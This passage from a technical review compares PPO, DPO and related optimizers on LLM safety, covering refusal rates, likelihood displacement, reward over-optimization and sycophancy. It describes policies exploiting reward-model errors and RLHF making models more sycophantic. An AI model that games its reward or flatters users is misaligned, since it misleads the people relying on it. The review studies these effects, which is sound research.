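The larger UltraFeedback reward model was clearly better in direct tests, and the policy trained with it gained 5 points on grade-school mathematics, but the policy's safety score barely changed. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO brought the safety score to 92.7, still within a point of the starting model's score.

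A ceiling effect explains part of this. If the SFT model's average of 91.8 includes its XSTest score of 85.3, its score on ToxiGen, the other half of the average, was about 98.3, which left almost no room for improvement. But XSTest had nearly 15 points of room, and the best-of-16 scores still stayed within about a point of the SFT model's, even for the mixture models, which were far better at recognizing safe answers.

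The reward models may have had few safe answers to choose from. If the SFT model refuses a particular harmful request 1% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal among 16 answers is only 15%. The other 85% of the time, even a perfect reward model would have to select a harmful answer. PPO has a similar limitation, since it can reinforce only answers that the policy generates.

The PPO comparison also supports only a narrow conclusion. On safety pairs, the 13B UltraFeedback reward model was barely better than chance and the 70B one not much better, so neither could give the policy much signal about safety. Ivison and colleagues also lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325 for the larger reward models, which are harder to over-optimize. The flat result therefore shows that a higher overall score on a reward-model benchmark is a poor predictor of safety when the starting model is already safe on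 the tests used, but not that accuracy about safety is irrelevant.

Cherednichenko and Klypa cite a similar 2024 finding about general performance, in which reward models that were not fully trained produced better language models than more accurate ones did. By contrast, when Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model and kept the objective unchanged, the share of safe answers rose from 64% to 75%, in a model that had much more room to improve than Tülu 2. A better test of how accuracy affects safety would start from such a model, include harmful prompts in training, and use reward models that differ mainly in how well they recognize harm.

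## Does it matter whether the optimizer is PPO, DPO or a variant?

In theory, PPO and DPO can reach the same policy. But when Xu and colleagues used each method to train the same model on the same set of safety comparisons, the results differed by 44 percentage points.

The experiments started from Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. The preference pairs came from the SafeRLHF dataset and were ranked by safety first, then helpfulness. The cost model released with Safe RLHF scored safety, and the matching reward model scored helpfulness relative to Beaver, the Safe RLHF group's own model. The "matched" starting model in the table was also fine-tuned on safe answers from the SafeRLHF dataset.

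| Training | Starting model | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | Alpaca | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO | Matched | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| DPO | Alpaca | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO | Matched | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, without pairs of two unsafe answers | Matched | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO, also without pairs of two safe answers | Matched | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | Matched | 86.7% | −3.22 |
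| Iterated DPO, round 2 | Matched | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterated DPO, round 4 | Matched | 99.9% | −2.96 |

Extra fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's answers before preference training raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points and PPO's by almost nothing. Xu and colleagues think DPO did badly without it because Alpaca's answers look so different from those in SafeRLHF. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites another analysis that found that DPO depends strongly on the SFT model it starts from. But the extra fine-tuning also teaches safe answers directly, so the better match may explain only part of the gain.

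In iterated DPO, the current model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and each round's model becomes the reference for the next. Because it needs both sampling and a reward model, it loses two of DPO's advantages.

All these DPO runs used the same base model and source of prompts, yet their safety rates range from 55.4% to 99.9%, a spread as wide as the gap between plain DPO and PPO. The lasting difference between DPO and PPO was in helpfulness. Only one DPO variant beat PPO's helpfulness score of 1.69, and it still scored lower than PPO from the matched starting point. The iterated models were slightly less helpful than the SFT model they were meant to improve.

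The two filters had the opposite effect on PPO. Its safety rate fell from 99.5% to 92.6% when the doubly unsafe pairs were removed, and was 94.9% when both kinds of pair were removed. On the fully filtered data, DPO was about one percentage point safer than PPO, although the PPO runs seem to have used the Alpaca start. PPO's helpfulness rose to 5.88 after the first filter and dropped to −8.04 after the second, when the model often declined to answer. Xu and colleagues explain that the reward model learns only about safety from the remaining pairs, and a refusal is always safe.

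For Llama 2, the paper's final benchmark lists only the fully filtered DPO run, so that table alone shows PPO leading by 3.7 points instead of 44. For the older Llama 1 7B, it lists 93.1% for DPO and 98.6% for PPO.

The judge, the Safe RLHF cost model, adds some uncertainty. Pandit and colleagues found that it flagged most of the safe answers in their test as unsafe, so the lower rates here may include many false alarms. PPO may also have benefited from this judge. It maximized the score of a reward model trained on SafeRLHF comparisons, so it could have learned to exploit mistakes that this model shared with the cost model.

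"PPO" also refers to more than one procedure. Xu and colleagues improved a basic version by normalizing the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy. A 34B model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems after SFT, 18.0% after basic PPO and 44.4% after PPO with all three changes. A developer who tried basic PPO on code might well have concluded that PPO doesn't work. On HH-RLHF dialogues, the same changes raised the average reward only from 0.706 to 0.718.

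### What DPO's loss leaves open

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for preferring PPO. They prove that any policy two-stage RLHF can produce also minimizes the DPO loss, but that two-stage RLHF cannot produce some of the policies that minimize the DPO loss. Their proof uses the earlier example with three answers, in which the first is preferred to the second in the only comparison and the reference model never gives the third.

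If the policy gives the first answer with probability a and the second with probability b, the reference model's equal probabilities for the two cancel and the loss is

DPO loss = log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

The third answer doesn't appear in it. With β at 0.1, three possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
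| Mostly the preferred answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Mostly the unseen answer | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.8999 | 0.41 |

The last policy has the lowest loss, although it nearly always gives a third answer that nobody has judged. That answer could be anything from a better refusal to a more harmful reply than either answer in the pair.

The KL penalty rules this policy out for PPO, but only because the reference model never gives the third answer. Real language models give every text some probability. Suppose the reference model gives the third answer 0.1% of the time and the reward model mistakenly scores it one point above the preferred answer. With β at 0.1, the odds of the third answer relative to the preferred one grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and the optimal policy gives the third answer about 98% of the time. PPO's protection therefore depends on how well the reward model scores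 answers outside its training data.

In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, the reward model overrated some answers that appeared in no preference pair. PPO still kept the probabilities of those answers low, while DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23. This supports the argument in a setting where the penalty was strong enough to limit the effect of the reward model's errors.

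### An average that rests on one data set

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on Tülu 2 13B, a model that was already safe by its own tests. They trained it with each optimizer on five data sets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each and giving PPO only prompts from the same set. PPO scored an average of 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, which was among PPO's largest advantages.

| Data set | Safety after DPO | Safety after PPO | Difference |
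|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 67.3 | 79.4 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | −0.1 |

The average gap comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena. On the other four data sets, PPO is 0.2 points behind on average, and no gap exceeds 0.7 points.

Gaps that small could easily be chance. XSTest has 450 prompts, so a model that is right 92% of the time has a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 450), or about 1.3 points. XSTest makes up half the safety score, so it alone contributes an error of about 0.6 points to each model's score and 0.9 points to the difference between two models. Because both models answered the same prompts, the true error of the difference is probably somewhat smaller. ToxiGen and the randomness of training add further error.

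The 12-point gap on the Arena data is too large to dismiss in this way, but it doesn't show that PPO made the model safer. Tülu 2 scored 91.8 before preference training, and its score fell by 12.4 points with PPO and by 24.5 with DPO.

A likely reason is that DPO trains directly on the recorded answers, including the toxic ones that Arena voters preferred, even if the model would rarely write them itself. PPO can reinforce only answers the model writes, and a safe model seldom writes toxic ones. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) makes a similar argument about group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average instead of using a value model. If a model is consistently safe at the start, harmful answers rarely appear in the group, so GRPO has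 little chance to reinforce them.

Sampling from the policy doesn't guarantee this protection. The same paper contrasts GRPO with an earlier experiment that used KTO, a variant of DPO that learns from single answers marked as good or bad. That experiment sampled one answer to each of 160 prompts per round and trained only on the ten answers with the highest reward and the ten with the lowest. A harmful answer that appeared once would make up 0.6% of the samples, but 5% of the training examples if it was among the ten with the highest reward.

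The same mechanism limits what a model can learn from PPO, but the Alpaca model that Xu and colleagues started from already gave safe answers 41.6% of the time, so PPO had plenty to reinforce.

### How training on refusals can reduce refusals

DPO can also fail when every label is right. Its loss depends on the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, but catastrophic if it moves to answers with the opposite meaning.

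They first showed this with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and forms of "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes".

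A simplified example shows the mechanism. A language model represents each word as a vector and scores it by how well it lines up with the model's current internal state. Suppose the vectors had only one dimension, running from negative to positive meaning, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. To favor "No" over "Never", training moves the internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never". That is −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, which points toward "Yes". After the state has moved two units in that direction, each word's score (its logit) has changed by twice the word's position:

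| Word | Position | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 5% | +2 | 76% |
| No | −1 | 80% | −2 | 22% |
| Never | −1.5 | 15% | −3 | 2% |

"No" was about 5 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 14 times as likely, so the DPO loss has gone down, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

Refusals can behave like "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B IT, which already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every training prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal was always preferred over a non-refusal. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals.

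DPO on these pairs cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training included no helpfulness data that would have discouraged refusals, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

#### Finding the pairs responsible

To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors:

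CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity. H_w is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is the inner product of H_w and H_l, which is large when they point the same way, minus the squared length of H_w. It is zero if the two sums are equal and −‖H_w‖² if they are at right angles.

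The researchers tested the score on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the probability of the chosen answers more in groups with higher scores, and raised it in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement.

For the refusal data, they adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. These were mostly pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer. DPO on this subset raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but with more than that, the refusal rate fell again.

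They also tried adding an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the model directly for giving the chosen answer. Meta did something similar for Llama 3. The term prevented the drop but increased refusals less than filtering did. The experiment doesn't show how either remedy affects responses to harmless requests.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also occurs on test data, where the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell sharply. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists further remedies, including DPOP, which adds a penalty to keep the chosen answer likely. Researchers are still looking for a general solution. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) investigates exactly when a DPO-style loss is stable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats pairs of similar answers as noisy. Instead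 of fitting a fixed loss to these pairs, it uses them to check whether a small change to the model helps.

### Do fresh answers make DPO safer?

Xu and colleagues' iterated runs seem to confirm the common advice that DPO works better with on-policy data, but Razin and colleagues' harmful pairs were also on-policy. When Razin and colleagues instead used answers from a variety of other models, labeled by people, the chosen answers became more likely and refusals didn't fall.

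The two results are compatible if the most important factor is whether the answers in a pair differ in safety. A model that is safe about half the time will often write one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt. A model that usually refuses will mostly write two refusals, and the preference between them will then depend on something other than safety. Xu and colleagues' filtering also suggests this, since removing pairs with matching safety labels raised DPO's safety rate by 24 points without any new answers.

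Pairs of two safe answers can cause displacement, but they don't always. After round 2 of iterated DPO, the model was safe 99.7% of the time, so nearly all the pairs in the next rounds must have contained two safe answers. Yet the safety rate stayed at 99.9%. This may be because the model represents safe answers that vary in content as less alike than two standard refusals.

Pairs with matching safety labels are common, and made up 82% of Meta's Llama 2 safety data. Meta used those pairs to train reward models, but a developer who ran DPO on similar data might see a smaller safety gain than expected, or even a loss.

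GRPO handles equally good answers differently. In its usual form, an answer's advantage is

advantage = ( reward − group average ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In GRPO, if every response in a group is a refusal and a program or classifier gives them all the same reward, every advantage is zero, so training on that prompt neither improves nor damages the model. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) tests several methods designed to reduce this "advantage collapse".

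The protection is weaker if a reward model gives the refusals slightly different scores. If half the refusals score 1.00 and half score 1.02, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 10. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a later version of GRPO removes normalization terms that bias training.

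### Cutting both answers to the same length

A small change to how DPO uses its preference pairs can also have a large effect. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, cut the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one and left the loss unchanged. They trained two models on SafeRLHF pairs, with the safer answer as the chosen one, and tested them on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. They used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the models' answers.

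| Model | Safety rate, DPO | Safety rate, DPO with equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.2% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.3% | 87.3% |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to the importance of the first few tokens, which largely determine whether an answer will be a refusal or a set of instructions. DPO adds up the log ratios of all the tokens, weighting them equally.

If the chosen refusal has 20 tokens and the rejected answer has 200, DPO can widen the gap in log probability between them by 1.8 just by lowering the log probability of each of the rejected answer's last 180 tokens by 0.01. Changing those late tokens hardly affects whether the model starts to comply. When both answers have only 20 tokens, the whole change has to come from those 20.

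Shortening the two answers in each preference pair helps less than also making them equal in length. Cutting each answer to a quarter, half or three quarters of its own length raised Mistral's DPO score on a general instruction-following test from 12.9 to between 14 and 17. Cutting both answers to the same length raised it to 24.7.

The method assumes that the better answer is already better near the beginning. Xiao and colleagues checked this by having a model complete the shortened answers and scoring the results. In three settings, the original ranking held 91% to 98% of the time. The assumption would be a poor one for a math solution where only the last line is wrong, or for an answer that opens with a warning and then gives the instructions anyway.

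With 500 test prompts, gains of 37 and 9 points are too large to be explained by chance in which prompts were chosen. But the safety comparison leaves out the models before DPO, so it's unclear whether plain DPO had helped Mistral at all. It also doesn't measure over-refusal, which could rise if training concentrates on the opening words of a refusal.

### PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on the same safety data

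Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to DPO. The best known differ from it as follows:

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap of 1/(2β) between the two log ratios, so unanimous judges don't widen it forever |
| KTO | Uses single answers marked as good or bad, with no need for pairs |
| SimPO | Drops the reference model, divides log probabilities by answer length and adds a margin |
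| ORPO | Drops the reference model and combines SFT with a preference term based on odds |

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on safety, factual accuracy, brevity, diversity and proactivity (whether a refusal offers useful alternatives). They trained LLaMA 7B, after SFT, on about 9,700 general comparisons and 10,800 from SafeRLHF. They also tried best-of-16 with the reward model trained for PPO.

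The table gives the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer, as judged by Llama 3.1 70B. The SafeRLHF prompts resemble the training data, while the other two sets come from different sources.

| Method | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
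| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

The four trained models are within 7 points of each other on the SafeRLHF prompts but up to 44 points apart on DataAdvisor. A developer who tested only on prompts like those used in training would have missed most of the difference between DPO and ORPO.

DPO did at least as well as PPO here, unlike in Xu and colleagues' first comparison. The choice of pairs may explain the difference. Janiak and colleagues used only SafeRLHF pairs in which one answer was safe and the other unsafe, much like the filtered data on which Xu and colleagues' DPO reached 95.8%.

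PPO and DPO differed more in style. DPO's refusals more often included useful alternatives, but its answers to ordinary prompts were long. PPO balanced the two better. Each of the four trained models wrongly refused about 5% or less of the harmless prompts. But most of those prompts were ordinary instructions, so they barely test how the models handle harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The ranking changed with the base model. Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2, without PPO. The model trained with KTO gave harmful answers to 16.9% of the BeaverTails prompts and the one trained with DPO to 42.4%, the reverse of their order on LLaMA. KTO also had the best results on the other two sets. The paper's conclusion that PPO and DPO "excel in safety" therefore holds only for its LLaMA results.

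#### Why best-of-N did so badly

Best-of-16 used the same reward model as PPO but was far less safe. The results in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) seem to favor best-of-N instead. In its experiments on summarization and on safety with BeaverTails prompts, best-of-N came close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO fell short of that limit even after an extensive search for good settings.

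The results are compatible because best-of-N can't move far from the starting model. Its KL divergence from that model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 samples, while Janiak and colleagues allowed PPO a divergence of up to about 6. PPO improves less per unit of divergence but can diverge further, and a model that answers 91% of a test's harmful prompts has to change a lot to stop answering them.

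Best-of-N also depends on variety among the samples. When Janiak and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more alike, best-of-16 gave harmful answers to 88.1% of the DataAdvisor prompts, hardly better than SFT alone.

### Twenty variants of DPO and no clear winner

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared these methods in about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models, using the same code, data and optimizer settings. Li tested the models mainly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and also on harder mathematics and general reasoning. Li did not measure safety outcomes such as refusals or harmful answers.

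One part compared plain DPO with 19 variants (Li's count of "20 variants" includes plain DPO) on a 1.5B model, using five random seeds for each. None was significantly better than DPO. ORPO had the highest average, 4.1 points above DPO's 49.8%. The p-value for that difference was 0.013, which would be significant in a single comparison, but Li required 0.0026 because there were 19. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points.

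The data support a weaker claim than Li's conclusion that the choice of loss function hardly matters, because the experiment could have missed an improvement of 2 or 3 points. Scores typically varied by about 2 points between seeds, so with five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 1.3 points. A variant needed a lead of about 5 points to pass Li's threshold. Li also used each variant's published default settings, and some variants might have done better with tuning.

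The rankings also depended on model size. At 1.5B, SimPO had the lowest GSM8K score of the main preference methods, 38.7%, against 49.1% for DPO and 54.4% for SFT. At 7B, SimPO was best with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9%, and SFT was last of the trained models with 76.4%. Part of the reversal came from formatting, because the strict scoring required answers in a set form that the 7B SimPO model was especially good at producing.

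Training on GSM8K had little effect on other benchmarks. The scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on harder mathematics. General benchmarks are therefore a poor way to measure an optimizer's effect on safety. A comparable study would have to train models of several sizes on safety data and measure their safety.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also found that most methods were close on general chat quality. On Llama 3.2 3B, DPO, GRPO, KTO and PPO scored between 6.2 and 6.5, while ORPO scored 2.1. ORPO also did much worse than the others on Qwen3 4B, but not on SmolLM 3B. Since ORPO also ranked first among Li's variants and last in the LLaMA safety tests, its results are hard to generalize across models and tasks.

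### Seeds, prompts and repeated samples

Chance affects comparisons like these in several ways, and a small error bar usually accounts for only one of them. Janiak and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the test prompts, so the intervals measure how much the results depend on the prompts, but not how much they would change if the researchers trained the models again.

Even researchers who repeat their training runs can underestimate the variation. Li found that changing the seed had no effect on the order of the training data in most of the original runs, because the software kept using its default seed. Three supposedly separate DPO runs on the 1.5B model all scored 51.18%. After Li fixed the bug, three new runs averaged 49.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. On the 3B model, two DPO runs that differed only in their seeds scored 16.45% and 12.43%.

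Small test sets also make it hard to tell whether one optimizer is better. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare PPO's and DPO's answers to 100 HH-RLHF prompts. PPO won 42, DPO won 30 and the rest were ties. With so few prompts, PPO's 12-point lead has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could be due to chance. Researchers would need roughly 2,000 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.3 points between two models that are safe about 92% of the time.

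A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used DPO to teach models to refuse attacks that misuse the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. After training, the average refusal rate was 3.8 times a stricter rate that required consistent refusal over repeated samples. For example, a model that refuses a request 80% of the time will refuse it ten times in a row only 11% of the time, so a user who can regenerate the answer has many chances to get a harmful one.

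Many evaluations don't capture this. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, published in October 2026, compares GRPO with DPO and several SFT methods on Qwen3 models, and calculates harmful-response rates from a single answer to each prompt. This rate estimates how often a model fails on the first try. Two optimizers could produce models with the same rate even if one model fails on the same few prompts every time and the other fails occasionally on all of them.

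## What do the strength of the KL penalty and the stopping rule change?

The KL penalty and the stopping rule both limit how far a model moves toward high-reward answers. The penalty determines where training would end if it ran long enough, and the stopping rule determines how close the model gets to that point. In the spyware example, the model starts out declining 20% of the time. With a penalty strength β of 0.5, it would eventually decline 65% of the time, and with a β of 0.1, 99.98%. The run with a β of 0.1 must pass through 65% on the way, so a developer who stopped it there would get the same policy as one who trained to the end with a β of 0.5.

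That works because, with only two possible answers, there is only one path from the starting model to the optimum. A real model has many more possible answers, so stopping early could produce a different policy than a strong penalty would.

### When a higher reward means worse answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy moves too far from its starting point. Human judgments at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a 6B reward model from InstructGPT in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a 1.2B policy against a smaller model's score, the proxy reward, using either PPO or best-of-N.

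The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimization. The smaller reward model scores some answers too high, and optimizing a policy harder for that score leads it to produce more of those answers.

Two formulas fit the gold reward well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b as constants fitted to each reward model, they are:

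best-of-N: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

For best-of-N, the reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and the gain falls to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula based on results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

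Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A 6B policy reached its peak gold reward at almost the same divergence as the 1.2B policy.

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, the gold reward at any given divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, which they describe as "akin to early stopping". But it raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

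The gold reward came from a model trained on the judgments of contractors who put helpfulness first, so it doesn't measure safety. The safest point in training could come before or after its peak.

### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO can over-optimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC. They tried seven values of β with each method and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the data set.

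For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak KL penalty, the 6.9B models usually performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The 1B model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results.

Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the training loss and the quality of the summaries. For a given model size, quality was also almost unrelated to how often the model ranked preference pairs correctly. A developer therefore can't decide when to stop DPO by watching the loss, and has to test the model's answers. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the rise and fall in quality as common among methods like DPO, and reports that its own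 method of controlling the penalty reaches a higher peak than DPO.

### How far can the data take a model?

A more recent result links the useful distance to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If K is smaller than log M, the policy could still gain by moving further. Beyond log M, more movement mainly exploits errors in the reward model.

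The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so collecting more data raises it slowly. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by log 10, or about 2.3. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the achievable gain by about 9%.

The proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, which is a considerable simplification. Aouad and colleagues also tested the formula with a 70B gold reward model and proxies of up to 4B parameters, using best-of-N and a direct reweighting of answers by reward. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. PPO needs far more divergence for the same improvement, so log M can't be used as a KL limit for a PPO run without adjustment.

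A weak KL penalty doesn't always lead to over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports an experiment with online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training. The smallest β tested produced the best gold rating, with the peak rising from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. The KL divergence at those peaks was only about 0.06 and 0.89, according to smoothed estimates. Even the run with the weakest penalty may not have moved far enough from the reference model to over-optimize, so the experiment doesn't establish a safe limit.

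### Which behaviors become more common?

A model's answers can improve on average while one bad behavior spreads. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when this happens at the closed-form optimum, where each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a weight of exp(r/β) and divided by Z. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of the coefficient here, so a large β there means a weak penalty.) Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Then

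share after − share before = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. After training, the behavior's share is the average of g · exp(r/β) over those answers, divided by Z, which is the average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the original share, the average of g, leaves the covariance divided by Z. Since Z is always positive, the behavior becomes more common exactly when its covariance with exp(r/β) is positive.

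For a behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't, this becomes

change in share = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Here p is the share before training, m₁ is the average weight of answers with the behavior and m₀ is the average weight of the rest.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 and every correction scores 0, then with β at 0.5 the weight is e, or about 2.72, for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections. Z is 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.34, and the rate of agreement rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 / 1.34, or about 20 percentage points. The table also shows what happens if agreeing scores 0.5 less than correcting.

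| | Sycophantic answers if agreeing scores 0.5 more | Sycophantic answers if agreeing scores 0.5 less |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 29% | 13% |
| β = 0.5 | 40% | 8% |
| β = 0.1 | 97% | 0.2% |

A weak penalty therefore makes whatever the reward favors more common, whether that is flattery or honesty, so its effect on safety depends on the reward. The preference behind these numbers is mild, since a reward gap of 0.5 in the Bradley-Terry model means that judges pick the favored answer 62% of the time.

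A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior. The policy that agrees 97% of the time has a divergence of about 1.5 from the starting model, less than the 1.8 that best-of-16 can reach.

Rare behaviors can also become more frequent. If the starting model agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same reward gap with β at 0.1 would raise that to 13%. This could matter for a habit such as abandoning a stated answer when the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found this habit largely absent from base models.

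#### When the direction changes

The strength of the penalty can decide whether a behavior becomes more or less common. Under a strong penalty, the average reward of each kind of answer determines which happens. As the penalty weakens, the few answers with the highest rewards matter more.

Shapira and colleagues give a general example, which I illustrate here with made-up numbers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% are excellent and score 3. The average correction then scores 0.3. With β at 2, sycophancy rises from 20% to 23%, because agreeing scores higher on average. With β at 0.5, it falls to 4%, because most of the model's answers are now excellent corrections. A developer who tested only one value of β could draw the wrong conclusion about the reward.

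A KL penalty also keeps some bad answers in the optimal policy. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that, with any KL penalty, making bad outputs rarer than they are in the optimal policy lowers the value of the objective.

### Do real reward models favor agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor sycophancy. They used factual questions where the user either added a mistaken guess or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Three public reward models, with 0.4B to 7B parameters, then scored the answers.

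On about 30% to 40% of the prompts, agreeing answers had the higher average score. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

They then ran best-of-N on a Llama 3 model that had been through SFT. As the theory predicts, drawing more samples made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the other prompts.

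A public PPO-trained version of that Llama 3 model was also more sycophantic than the SFT version. This is weaker support because it comes from one model trained with a single β.

The 30% to 40% figure could be too high or too low. The instruction to agree may also have made answers more encouraging or more confident, and reward models may score that style higher regardless of content. The theory assumes unlimited preference data and a perfect optimizer.

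#### Where the gap in reward comes from

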